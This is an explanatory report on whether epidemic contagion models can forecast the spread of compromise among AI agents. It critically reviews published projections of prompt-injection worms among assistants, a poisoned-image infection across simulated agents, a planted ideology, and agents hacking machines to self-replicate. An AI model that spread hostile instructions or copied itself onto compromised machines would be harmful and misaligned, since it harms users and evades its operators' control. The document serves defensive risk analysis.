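# How far to trust simple contagion models when forecasting the spread of failure among AI systems

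## What a simple contagion model says and what it assumes

An AI agent is an AI model that runs with tools, memory or messages and can act over many steps. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents. They exchange messages, edit the same files and keep notes that they reread in later sessions, and anything that changes one agent's behavior can spread to others by the same routes. Since 2024, several research groups have described this spread with the equations epidemiologists use for influenza or measles, and some have projected how much of a large population of agents a hostile instruction would take over. The equations are short and well understood, but that doesn't mean they fit agents.

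### What counts as an infected agent

Researchers use "infection" for different events. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), it is a hostile instruction stored in an assistant's private memory. Alice's assistant reads a report containing the instruction, stores it, and later reproduces it in a document that Bob's assistant reads. The two assistants never exchange messages, and the instruction spreads only through the documents their owners share.

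The infection can also be a goal that an agent takes up. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted an ideology in one of six coding agents. They counted another agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated that ideology, which meant a score of 3 out of 3 from a language model judge. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) counts a session, meaning one run of an agent with its accumulated context, as infected once it proposes or carries out a prohibited action. The model's weights don't change, so the same model can be infected in one session and clean in the next. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, requiring the instruction to survive a restart, take effect when the agent starts again, and reach other agents without the attacker's help.

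All of these are forms of compromise, a state in which an agent follows an unsafe or hostile instruction or strategy. Self-replication is different because it adds agents to the population instead of changing existing ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a working replica of itself, with weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision.

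Infection rates depend on what a study counts as an infection. An agent that stores a hostile instruction and never passes it on would fail the *AgentWorm* test but could count as a case in another study, so rates from studies with different criteria can't be used interchangeably in one equation.

### The equations

In a simple contagion model, each contact with an affected member carries the same fixed chance of passing the condition on. The classic example is the SIR model, which Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, trace to Kermack and McKendrick's work of 1927. It sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered members. Write s, i and r for the three shares, which always add up to 1:

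ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

dr/dt = γ i

The term β s i is the flow of new cases. A new case requires an infected member to meet a susceptible one, and if members meet at random, the frequency of these meetings is proportional to the product of the two shares. The transmission rate β is how often members meet multiplied by the chance that a meeting passes the condition on. The term γ i is the flow of recoveries, where γ is the recovery rate and 1/γ is the average time a member stays infected.

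For agents, it is easier to think in rounds. Each round, a compromised agent reaches c other agents (contacts per cycle). Each of those agents has a probability p (the adoption probability) of becoming compromised and able to pass the condition on. A compromised agent also has a probability g (the cleanup probability) of being restored each round. Then β = cp and γ = g.

Recovered members of an SIR population never catch the condition again. In the SIS model they go straight back to being susceptible:

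ds/dt = −β s i + γ i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

Whether to model a recovered agent as susceptible or immune depends on the cleanup. If an operator wipes an agent's memory and restarts it with the same model and inbox, the agent is susceptible again, so Wu and colleagues allow a reset session to be reinfected. The agent is closer to immune if the operator also closes the route by which the infection entered.

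At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and both models reduce to di/dt = (β − γ) i. Cases grow exponentially if β exceeds γ and die away if it does not. Epidemiologists express the same condition through the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a fully susceptible population. Spread can take off only if R0 is above 1. As susceptible members run out, each case causes fewer new ones, and R, written without the zero, is the average number that a case causes at a given moment. Both R0 and R depend on the setting as well as on what is spreading. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes R0 as holding "under a given set of behavioral and environmental conditions", and an instruction that spreads well in one company's setup may not spread in another's.

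### Three results with numbers

How much of the population does an SIR outbreak reach in the end? Call that share z. In the version set out by Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026), in *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size*, each infected member makes R0 infectious contacts on average and picks each contact at random from the whole population. By the end, the average member has therefore received R0 × z infectious contacts. When contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none at all is exp(−R0 z), and the members who received none are exactly the ones who escaped. So 1 − z = exp(−R0 z), or

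z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but solving it numerically gives a z of about 31% for an R0 of 1.2, 58% for 1.5 and 80% for 2.

The SIS model has no final size, because members can catch the condition again. If R0 is above 1, the infected share settles where new cases and recoveries balance. Setting β s i equal to γ i gives s = 1/R0, so the infected share is 1 − 1/R0.

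| R0 | SIR: share ever affected | SIR: share affected at the peak | SIS: share affected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 6% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 50% |

With an R0 of 2, the SIR outbreak ends with nobody infected, while the SIS population stays half compromised indefinitely. The transmission and cleanup rates are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether a cleaned agent can be compromised again.

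Both results describe averages in a large population, but early in an outbreak there are too few cases to average over. Getz, Salter and Vissat (2022), in *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics*, reserve such equations for outbreaks that have already taken hold in populations of tens of thousands or more. The simulated workplaces and households in *Share-Borne AI Virus* have 3 to 12 agents each. Modellers treat the early phase as a branching process, which follows cases from one generation to the next, like a family tree. Suppose each compromised agent reaches 10 others, each of those adopts the instruction with probability 0.15, and cleanup takes exactly one round. Then R = c × p = 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, and the expected number of new cases in the tenth generation is 1.5^10, or about 58.

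Actual spread can differ greatly from that expected number by chance. With these values, the spread from a single seed has a 37% chance of dying out, even though R is well above 1. The chance that five independent seeds all die out is less than 1%. These chances also change if a few agents do most of the spreading. Slower cleanup raises R, so if an agent is restored with probability g = 0.5 per round, it spreads for two rounds on average and R doubles to 3. In general, R0 = c p / g. Wu and colleagues build their R0 the same way, multiplying the number of handoffs during a session's infected lifetime by the chance of adoption.

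### How errors compound

The branching process requires an estimate of R, and any error in that estimate compounds with each generation. If the true value is 1.65 and the estimate is 1.5, the number of new cases is 10% above the projection in the first generation. By the tenth, it is above the projection by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1 to the tenth power), with 150 new cases instead of 58. R is itself calculated from c, p and g, so errors in those estimates multiply too. If the true c and the true p are both 10% above their estimates, the factor after ten generations is 6.7. If the true g is also 10% below its estimate, the factor is about 19.

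The final size is much less sensitive to errors in R0. Raising R0 from 1.5 to 1.65 increases the final size from 58% to 67% of the population. This is not true near the threshold, where an R0 estimate of 1.05 that might be off by 10% either way could mean anything from no outbreak to one that reaches a quarter of the population.

In early 1978, influenza spread through an English boarding school with 763 boys, a population about as closed and evenly mixed as real ones get. Pereira (2025) estimates R0 for this outbreak in two ways in *Epidemics models in Networks*, a set of lecture notes. The first uses growth over one early day and an infectious period of two days, which gives an R0 of about 3.2 and a predicted peak of 247 sick boys. The second uses the number of boys who were never infected, 19, which gives an R0 of about 3.8 and a predicted peak of 293. The actual peak was 296. The second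 estimate was more accurate, but it required the final count, which nobody has while an outbreak is still growing.

### The assumptions in plain words

The best-known assumption is well-mixing, which means that every member of the population is equally likely to meet every other. It does not hold for most infections, according to *An approach to and web-based tool for infectious disease outbreak intervention analysis*, and it would not hold for agents that mostly exchange files within one team. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated a crowd of agents that could perceive only those nearby and saw alarm move outward from its source as a front. Distance from the source mattered in that crowd, but a well-mixed model does not include distance.

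The contagion model also assumes that all members are identical, with the same c, p and g. AI agents may fit this assumption better than people do, since thousands of them can run on the same AI model with the same instructions. Populations that mix AI models do not fit it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the same planted ideology caught on with some models but not with others.

The model assumes that the rates stay constant throughout the outbreak. In practice, operators who notice something odd disconnect agents or speed up cleanup, which epidemiologists call behavioural feedback. The infectious material can change as well. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that when assistants have to carry an instruction from memory alone, they summarise, paraphrase or drop parts of it, and the attack weakens with every hop. In that case p falls along the chain, and a value measured on the first hop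 is too high for the fifth.

The model also assumes that the chance of adoption, p, is the same at every contact, so an agent that has ignored an instruction four times is as likely to adopt it on the fifth exposure as on the first. With p at 0.15, 44% of agents would still not have adopted it after five exposures. If agents instead adopt an instruction only after several colleagues repeat it, a single seed may fail to spread it while a cluster of seeds spreads it quickly through the population, and no single value of p reproduces both outcomes.

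The model assumes a closed population, with nobody joining or leaving. That is reasonable for a school in January, but less so for AI agents, because operators start and delete them all the time and a program that copies itself adds new members.

Finally, the model assumes that the condition passes only from member to member. Epidemiologists do not use the plain SIR model for diseases that spread through water or food. A poisoned document in a shared folder resembles a contaminated well, because it can go on infecting readers after the agent that wrote it has been cleaned. Agents can also go wrong without any exposure. Wu and colleagues call this accidental mutation and point out that tiny probabilities add up. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an unsafe strategy, 100,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of starting at least one. A bigger problem for the modeller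 is that many agents may fail together because they share a flaw or an input. This is a common-cause failure, in which nothing passes between the agents. On a chart of cases over time, it can look like very fast contagion, and fitting an SIR curve to it will give an R0 even though the process has none.

### What a user wants to know, and how sure anyone can be

Whether spread will take off is the easiest thing to predict, at least when R0 is far from the threshold of 1. If R0 is estimated at 3 but is really 1.5, the model is still right to predict takeoff, although the spread may die out by chance in the first few cases.

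How fast an outbreak grows depends on both R0 and how long agents stay compromised. With an R0 of 1.5, cases double about every 1.4 hours if agents stay compromised for an hour on average, and about every 1.4 days if they stay compromised for a day. *Stochastic epidemics in a heterogeneous community* (2020) gives R0 as 1 plus the ratio of the growth rate to the recovery rate, so a modeller who can see how fast cases are growing and knows how long they last can estimate R0 without counting contacts.

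The date of the peak is far harder to forecast. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an SIR model with confinement to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched past cases well, but its forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, with only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and the peak came around 18 April. The forecasts fanned out in the same way when Castro and colleagues replaced the Spanish figures with noise-free data generated by the model itself, so bad data were not the main problem. Many slightly different parameter values fit the growing phase about equally well but lead to different forecasts after it.

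The final size of an outbreak depends little on timing and heavily on the assumptions about mixing, immunity and who belongs to the population. A modeller can therefore estimate early growth well and final size poorly, or the reverse.

Any of these outputs can be a forecast or a projection. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and a projection is a statement about what would happen if stated conditions held. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, though usage varies. The British government modellers described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness* use "projection" only when present conditions continue, and "scenario" when conditions change. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting, but a projection is harder to test because its conditions may never occur. If a projection has agents spreading an instruction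 for thirty rounds with no response from their operators, and the operators respond in round four, the outcome does not refute it. Readers have to judge how likely the conditions are, because a projection usually leaves that open.

Runge and colleagues suggest that a modeller can turn scenarios into a forecast by choosing ones that together cover the important uncertainties, assigning each a probability, and combining them. Doing this for AI agents would require evidence about the likely ranges of c, p and g in real deployments. Wu and colleagues measured how often agents carry out a harmful action after exposure, but they list contact rates, recovery rates and R0 among the quantities that still require instrumented experiments on whole clusters of agents.

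## The projections that have been made for AI agents

Between 2024 and 2026, four research teams applied equations like these to AI agents. One projected that a worm would keep about 95% or more of 40,000 personal assistants infected, and another that a self-copying model would reach 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Each figure combines inputs the researchers measured with inputs they chose, and the chosen inputs often affect the result more.

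### A million agents in random pairs

The earliest of the four projections, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), appeared when agents that could look at images were still new. It simulated populations of up to a million agents that chatted in pairs about pictures. Each agent ran on a small open model and kept an album of the last ten images it had seen. In every round, a random half of the agents each asked a partner from the other half about an image, which then went into the partner's album. The researchers planted a harmful image in the population and counted an agent as infected if it carried the image and produced a preset harmful text word for word.

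Their equation tracks i, the share of agents carrying the image. Let p be the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes the image to a clean partner, and g the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Then

i in the next round = i + ½ p i (1 − i) − g i

The ½ is there because a carrier asks the questions in only half of the rounds. In the earlier notation, c is 0.5 and R0 is p/(2g). The image dies out if p is at most 2g. Otherwise, as in the SIS model, the share of agents carrying it settles at 1 − 2g/p. For example, if p is 0.8 and g is 0.1, the share stays at 75% indefinitely.

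Growth is fastest when every transfer succeeds and no agent loses the image. Even then, each carrier produces only half a new carrier per round on average, so the number of carriers multiplies by at most 1.5 each round. At that pace, one carrier becomes a million in roughly 34 rounds. Because growth is exponential, the time to saturation rises with the logarithm of the population (log N), and a population a thousand times larger needs only about 17 more rounds. Gu and colleagues put the difference at about 14 rounds because they replaced the round-by-round equation with a continuous one, in which carriers multiply by about 1.65 per round instead of 1.5.

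The paper's million-agent run started with 1,024 carriers, although its opening figure describes the run as starting from one agent and reaching nearly 100% after 27 to 31 rounds. Starting from one agent, the spread would take 34 rounds to produce a million carriers even if it never slowed down. According to the experimental section, the researchers planted the image in one of every 1,024 agents to save computing time. From that start, the equation with perfect transfer gives 96.3% after 22 rounds, and the simulation reached 96.2%. A single carrier would have needed about 17 more rounds, or 39 in all, give or take one or two because of chance in the early rounds.

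The simulation's design also largely determined the close match. Random pairing guarantees a well-mixed population, so the simulation could not test whether real agents mix that way. It did show that one image could keep working on a million agents with different roles, albums and conversations.

Changes to the set-up mattered more in smaller populations of 256 agents. When the agents' conversations were longer and more varied, the infected share at round 16 was 81% instead of 91%. With one version of the image, reducing the albums from ten pictures to two lowered the infected share from 78% to 54%, because newer pictures soon push the image out of a short album. In a few runs with weaker images, the carriers stopped producing the exact text, so the runs look like failed outbreaks by the paper's criterion even though the image kept spreading.

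Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that brings p below 2g. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, kept the same equation and tested such a defence. Each agent checks itself for infection before it talks to others and deletes the image if it finds any, which raises the cleanup rate, g. The largest share of agents ever infected fell from over 95% to below 5.47%. The agents mixed as thoroughly as before, so a high enough cleanup rate can stop this kind of spread even in a population built to favour it.

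### A worm among 40,000 assistants

Zhang and colleagues made their projection for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine and exchanges messages with other people and agents through messaging apps. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The team ran 2,250 laboratory trials on five AI models, with three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful instruction. As in the strict test described earlier, a trial counted as successful only if the instruction persisted, took effect and spread.

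The success rate was 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5, 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.56 for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5. With 450 trials per model, sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points either way. Each rate averages over equal numbers of attempts through the three routes, and success varied a lot by route. Against GLM-5, 90% of attempts through an add-on package succeeded, but only 39% of those through a web page or a direct message did. An assistant that received more attempts through one route than the others would have a different p.

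The projection uses these rates as p in an SIS model. The other inputs are assumptions: that every compromised agent reaches five others per cycle (c = 5), that owners restore 5% of compromised agents per cycle (g = 0.05), and that all 40,000 agents run on the same model and mix evenly.

The calculation is easy to rebuild. During one cycle, a compromised agent turns into 1 + cp compromised agents, counting itself. Cleanup then leaves a share 1 − g of them. Zhang and colleagues convert both steps into continuous rates, ln(1 + cp) for spread and −ln(1 − g) for cleanup, and the long-run compromised share is

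1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + cp)

For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, cp is 5 × 0.40 = 2. The spread rate is therefore ln 3, or 1.10, and with a cleanup rate of 0.051 the long-run share is 95.3%. For Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant model, the long-run share is 96.9%, only 1.6 points higher.

Compromised agents multiply faster with Minimax-M2.5, by about 4.9 per cycle compared with 2.85 for Kimi-K2.5. If growth never slowed, going from one case to 40,000 would take about 7 cycles with Minimax-M2.5 and 10 with Kimi-K2.5. An earlier passage of the paper puts saturation with Minimax-M2.5 at about 5 cycles, but at this growth rate a single case would become only about 3,000 in that time.

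### Whether cleanup can stop it

The paper also considers the case where owners restore half of all compromised agents every cycle. The long-run share of compromised agents then falls to between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. From this the paper concludes that "cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise".

Their own model contradicts this as a general claim. Compromised agents multiply by (1 + cp)(1 − g) per cycle, and spread dies out when that product is below 1. This happens when

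g > 1 − 1/(1 + cp)

At c = 5, cleanup has to exceed 67% per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for Minimax-M2.5. Those rates are demanding but not impossible. At c = 0.5 and p = 0.40, 17% is enough. In one of the paper's charts, the curve for c = 1, the average p of 0.63 and a cleanup rate (g) of 0.50 stays at zero.

The table applies the paper's formula to a wider range of inputs. The values of p are the highest and lowest from the trials.

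| c | p | Cleanup per cycle that ends spread | Long-run share, g = 0.05 | Long-run share, g = 0.20 | Long-run share, g = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 81% | 97% | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 67% | 95% | 80% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 46% | 92% | 63% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 29% | 85% | 34% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 30% | 85% | 36% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 17% | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 8% | 36% | 0 | 0 |
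| 0.1 | 0.40 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With c at 5 and g at 0.05, any p between 0.40 and 0.84 gives about the same long-run share, so the result of the 2,250 trials hardly matters. Changing c has a much larger effect. With p at 0.40 and g at 0.05, lowering c from 5 to 0.1 takes the long-run share from 95% to zero. The speed of spread also depends heavily on c. After ten cycles, one case becomes about 17 if c is 1 and about 35,000 if c is 5, ignoring the limit set by the size of the population.

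The thresholds also depend on when cleanup happens. In this formula, owners can catch a new case in the same cycle in which it arose. If every new case instead gets one full cycle to spread before anyone can clean it, the condition for dying out is the earlier one, cp/g below 1. With c = 5 and p = 0.40, no cleanup rate would then be high enough, since g cannot exceed 1. At c = 0.5, the threshold rises only from 17% to 20%. So for highly connected agents, the paper's pessimistic conclusion about cleanup is right only if agents pass things on faster than their owners can react.

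The model measures time in interaction cycles rather than hours, which makes its inputs hard to judge. Restoring 67% of compromised agents per cycle would be unrealistic if a cycle lasted a minute but ordinary if it lasted a week. A single contact in the trials could also involve up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each, and the projection assumes that every compromised agent completes five such contacts per cycle.

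### Repeated attempts and longer chains

The same paper contains two sets of measurements that its projection leaves out. One set measures how often an infected agent succeeds when it can try again after the other agent resists. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 0.54 on the first attempt and 0.78 after up to three. If every attempt had the same chance of success, as a simple contagion model assumes, the rate after up to three would be 0.90 (1 − 0.46³). The last column below gives the same calculation for each model.

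| Model | Success on first attempt | Success after up to three attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

All five models fell short of the figure expected if attempts were independent, GLM-5 by 30 points. Part of the gap must come from pooling routes and instructions that differ in difficulty, since the hard combinations are the ones left for a second try. But a contagion model with a single p ignores those differences too. It assumes that enough exposure will compromise any agent, which is how it reaches 96% for GLM-5. If, at the other extreme, the 44% of GLM-5 trials that withstood three attempts represent agents that would never give in, the compromised share could never pass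 56%. The truth is probably between the two, but three attempts per trial are too few to show where.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of transmission for up to five hops. When the instruction travelled as a fixed web page or add-on package, it arrived unchanged, and the success rate per hop was 0.86 for web pages and 0.96 for packages. When agents had to write the instruction out themselves, it became vaguer and less commanding along the way. These chains lasted 3.0 hops on average, with a success rate of 0.74 per hop, although the same route had succeeded in 96% of single trials on Minimax-M2.5. By the time the projected outbreak has spread through the whole population, a typical case is five or six hops from the first, which is as far as the longest chains tested or one hop farther.

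In the two routes that keep the instruction intact, every infected agent points its contacts to the same page or package, so removing that one item would cut the route for all of them at once. The SIS model cannot represent this, because it allows only for cleaning agents one by one.

One omission makes the projection too low, because an agent can pass the instruction on without carrying it out. Kimi-K2.5 blocked the harmful action in many trials, so its overall success rate was only 0.40, but 55% of exposed agents still passed the instruction to others. The better value of p for an equation about spread is therefore 0.55. The difference is largest when an owner restricts which commands an assistant may run. In tests on four models, this restriction cut the overall success rate to zero, but 70% of exposed agents still spread the instruction.

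Running the assistant's tools in an isolated container stopped the spread completely, but none of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had this protection switched on. This is some evidence that p is not zero in real use, though publicly posted files may not be typical. The researchers expect real spread to be slower than in their test set-up, with less success per hop, because real channels are full of unrelated messages and a person might notice an odd request and step in. The projection does not adjust for this.

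### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

The third projection is about self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the security lab Palisade Research, reports how often an AI model could break into a test computer and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

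Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%), and the open model Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47 (19%). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rates to about 73%, 15% and 7%. Excluding refusals makes less sense for an agent acting on its own than for a person who releases such a system on purpose. That person can reword the request until the model agrees.

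Palisade also built a public simulator. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured success rates and times, lets every copy make further copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. At the rates measured for Opus, it produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade presents this figure as an upper limit.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the projection depends on the success rate. If every copy repeatedly tries to copy itself, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of copies multiplies by 1 + p each round. With p at 0.81, reaching 13,000 copies takes 16 rounds, or one every 45 minutes over twelve hours. At the same pace, a p of 0.19 gives about 16 copies after twelve hours, and a p of 0.06 gives two or three.

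The lower rates are relevant because Opus could not copy itself. It is available only through its maker's servers, so in the experiment it installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Projecting continued growth at 81% therefore requires assuming that the copies are as capable as Opus, and the experiment did not produce such copies. When Qwen3.5-122B attacked from machines that earlier runs had taken over, its success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. So p was not constant along the chain, although the target changed at each hop and the drop may reflect harder targets more than weaker copies.

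In a separate run, a smaller Qwen model did complete such a chain. It started from one machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, leaving a working copy on each. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt. One completed chain shows that this can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate the success rate a forecast needs.

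The simulator's largest assumption is that targets never run out. A full day of growth at the same pace would produce about 170 million copies, each needing a machine with at least one data-centre graphics processor. The test machines were deliberately easy to attack, with a single weakness and no further defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. There was also no cleanup, so g was zero. Under those conditions, any p above zero gives exponential growth, and only the rate is uncertain.

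### A forum that every agent reads

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 published designs for AI agents that trade on financial markets. They also asked when one compromised agent could start an outbreak. Their model is the branching process described earlier, with R = c × p, where c is the number of agents that read a message carrying the hostile instruction. They call this number fan-out. The chance q that spread from one agent eventually dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

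q = (1 − p + pq)^c

The right-hand side is the chance that each of the c readers either does not adopt the instruction or starts a spread that also dies out.

Wang and Saxena took their values of p from published tests of how often models obey instructions hidden in material they read. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in one of these tests, obeyed 10.7% of the time. At that rate, R passes 1 once a message has ten readers. The chance of an outbreak from one compromised agent is 14% with ten readers and 85% with twenty. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which obeyed 29.6% of the time, four readers are enough to bring R above 1.

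These tests measured whether agents obeyed the instruction but did not check whether they passed it on, which p also requires, so Wang and Saxena call their values upper reference points. If only half of the agents that obey also pass the instruction on, p for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 5.35%, ten readers are no longer enough for an outbreak, and the chance of an outbreak with twenty readers drops from 85% to about 13%.

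In StockAgent, one of the reviewed designs, every agent reads every post on a shared forum. Fan-out equals the population minus one, so R grows with the size of the forum. At a p of 10.7%, R is 1.07 with 11 agents and about 43 with 400. Broadcast channels therefore warrant caution, since making a model ten times more resistant does not lower R if ten times as many agents read each message.

However, the branching process is a poor guide to what happens next in such a forum, because it assumes that each new case reaches agents that have not yet seen the instruction, whereas all posts in a forum have the same readers. With 400 agents, the first post would compromise about 43 of them, and every later post would go to agents that had already seen the instruction and resisted it. The size of the outbreak then depends on how often those agents give in on later exposures, and the trials by Zhang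 and colleagues suggest that they would do so less often than on the first.

The equation also treats the readers as independent, although 12 of the 15 designs run on the same family of models. Identical agents that read an identical post may well react the same way. A rate of 10.7% could then mean that about one hostile post in ten works on nearly every reader and the rest work on almost none. With twenty readers, the chance of an outbreak would be close to 11% instead of 85%, but an outbreak would affect nearly every reader at the first step.

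The same study includes a simulated market in which the agents do not message each other. When 400 agents read one fake headline, they all sold within one decision cycle, and the market crashed in every run. This is a common-cause failure, which a reproduction number does not measure. The result is also sensitive to assumptions about timing. When each agent traded on its own schedule, with cycles of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 agents still did so in 97%.

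### Measured and assumed inputs

All four projections use some measurement of p, but none uses a value of c observed in a working deployment or includes cleanup by real operators. The simulation of image-sharing agents derives g from the length of the album, the OpenClaw projection assumes a g of 5%, and Palisade's simulator has no g. The trading-agent model lets each case spread once and then stop.

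| Projection | What the researchers measured | What they assumed | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Whether the image passed on and took effect, in simulated chats | Random pairs (c = 0.5), albums of ten images, no operators | Nearly all of a million agents within 32 rounds, from 1,024 carriers |
| Zhang and colleagues | p of 0.40 to 0.84 by model, in 2,250 trials | c = 5, g = 0.05, even mixing, identical agents, constant p | 95% to 97% of 40,000 agents compromised in the long run |
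| Palisade's simulator | Success rate and time per copy, on weak targets | Unlimited known targets, no cleanup, constant p | 13,000 copies in twelve hours, as an upper limit |
| Wang and Saxena | Nothing new; p comes from published tests of obedience | Every agent that obeys passes the instruction on; independent readers | Ten readers per message bring R above 1 at a p of 10.7% |

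## What changes when contacts and agents are unequal

The equations behind all four projections give every agent the same number of contacts and the same chance of adoption. Real populations vary in both, and epidemiologists have worked out how much this matters. Ignoring the variation can make a projection too high or too low, so a single safety margin can't correct for it.

### Repeated contacts and closed teams

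An agent that exchanges files with the same few colleagues every day soon runs out of new ones to infect. To measure this effect, Smieszek, Fiebig and Scholz (2009), in *Models of epidemics*, simulated outbreaks among 20,000 people who either met new contacts every day or met the same ones throughout. If a case stays infectious for t rounds and its contacts are always new, R0 is c × p × t. If they are always the same, it is

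R0 = (c − 1) × [1 − (1 − p)^t]

The case caught the condition from one of its c contacts, which leaves c − 1 it could infect. The expression in brackets is the chance that a contact catches it in at least one of t exposures, which cannot exceed 1 however long the case stays infectious.

For example, let t be 14 and choose p so that c × p × t is 1.6. With new contacts every round, an outbreak that takes off reaches 64% of the population. With four fixed contacts, R0 drops to 1.00, which is too low for a large outbreak. With twenty fixed contacts, it drops only to 1.46. Projections that ignore repeated contacts are therefore too high, mainly when each member has few contacts and each contact carries a low risk. Smieszek and colleagues consider random mixing acceptable for measles, which spreads easily through casual contact, but not for Ebola, which requires close contact.

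In the OpenClaw projection, c is 5, g is 0.05, and the lowest measured p is 0.40, so the formula R0 = cp/g gives 40. If the five contacts are always the same, a newly compromised assistant has only four others left to infect. Its chance of infecting each of them before its owner cleans it is 93%, so R0 is about 3.7. The worm would still spread, but much more slowly than it would with an R0 of 40. The long-run share of assistants compromised would stay high because a cleaned assistant goes back to the same compromised contacts.

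Contacts also cluster, meaning that an agent's contacts are often in contact with each other. Suppose agents work in teams of five, and a compromised agent always compromises its four teammates and, on average, 0.1 agents in other teams. The outbreak dies out, even though the first case causes an average of 4.1 new cases, enough for explosive growth if later cases did the same. The teammates have no one left to compromise within the team, and the five agents together compromise only 0.5 agents in other teams on average. To keep going, the outbreak would need each agent to compromise an average of more than 0.2 agents in other teams.

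In simulations by Smieszek and colleagues, clustering widened the gap between the results for random and repeated contacts, but a few random contacts a day made it much easier for a disease to escape from one group into others. A model that ignores clustering therefore also forecasts too much spread, and the number of contacts between teams can matter more than the total number of contacts.

Fitting a random-mixing model to a real outbreak makes up for the missing structure by setting the number of contacts or the chance of transmission too low. The model may then match the outbreak's size but still misjudge how much reducing contacts would help.

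### A few agents with many contacts

Some agents, such as a coordinator that assigns work to a whole fleet, have far more contacts than others. These hubs are more likely to catch a condition, and they pass it on to more agents when they do. The average number of contacts is therefore not enough to calculate R0.

To see why, follow a link from a compromised agent to one of its contacts. An agent with 100 contacts is at the end of 100 links, so this method is 20 times as likely to find it as an agent with five. If m is the mean number of contacts in the population and v is the variance, the agents found this way have m + v/m contacts on average. One of those contacts is the agent that passed the condition on, which leaves m + v/m − 1. Let T be the chance that the condition crosses a link before cleanup. Then

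R0 = T × (m + v/m − 1)

and spread can take off only if T is above 1/(m + v/m − 1). Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, give the equivalent result for members who keep changing partners. There, variation multiplies R0 by 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation, or the standard deviation divided by the mean.

If 1,000 agents have five contacts each, the variance is zero and T must exceed 25% for failure to spread widely. If instead 990 of them have four contacts and the other ten are hubs with 104 each, the mean is still five, but the variance is 99 and the threshold drops to 4.2%. When T is 10%, R0 is 0.4 in the equal population and 2.4 in the one with hubs. A model that used only the average number of contacts would predict no widespread failure in either population, which underestimates the risk in the one with hubs.

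Putting the correct R0 of 2.4 into the well-mixed final-size equation causes the opposite error. The equation gives a final size of 88%, while solving for the network itself gives about 10%. The network figure is lower because an outbreak that takes off reaches about nine of the ten hubs but only about one in ten of the other agents, which pass the condition on too rarely to keep it going once the hubs have recovered and become immune. Protecting just the ten hubs in advance would lower R0 from 2.4 to about 0.24.

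In some networks, the hubs have so many contacts that the epidemic threshold almost disappears. In a scale-free network, the share of members with a given number of contacts falls as a power of that number, so a few members have enormous numbers of contacts. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found that such networks have no epidemic threshold, so an infection can persist however low its transmission rate. They developed the model partly to explain data on computer viruses. The result holds when the exponent is between 2 and 3, where the variance in the number of contacts grows without limit as the network grows. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* adds that the infected share is exponentially small at low transmission rates, which matches the real viruses that lingered for a long time on few machines.

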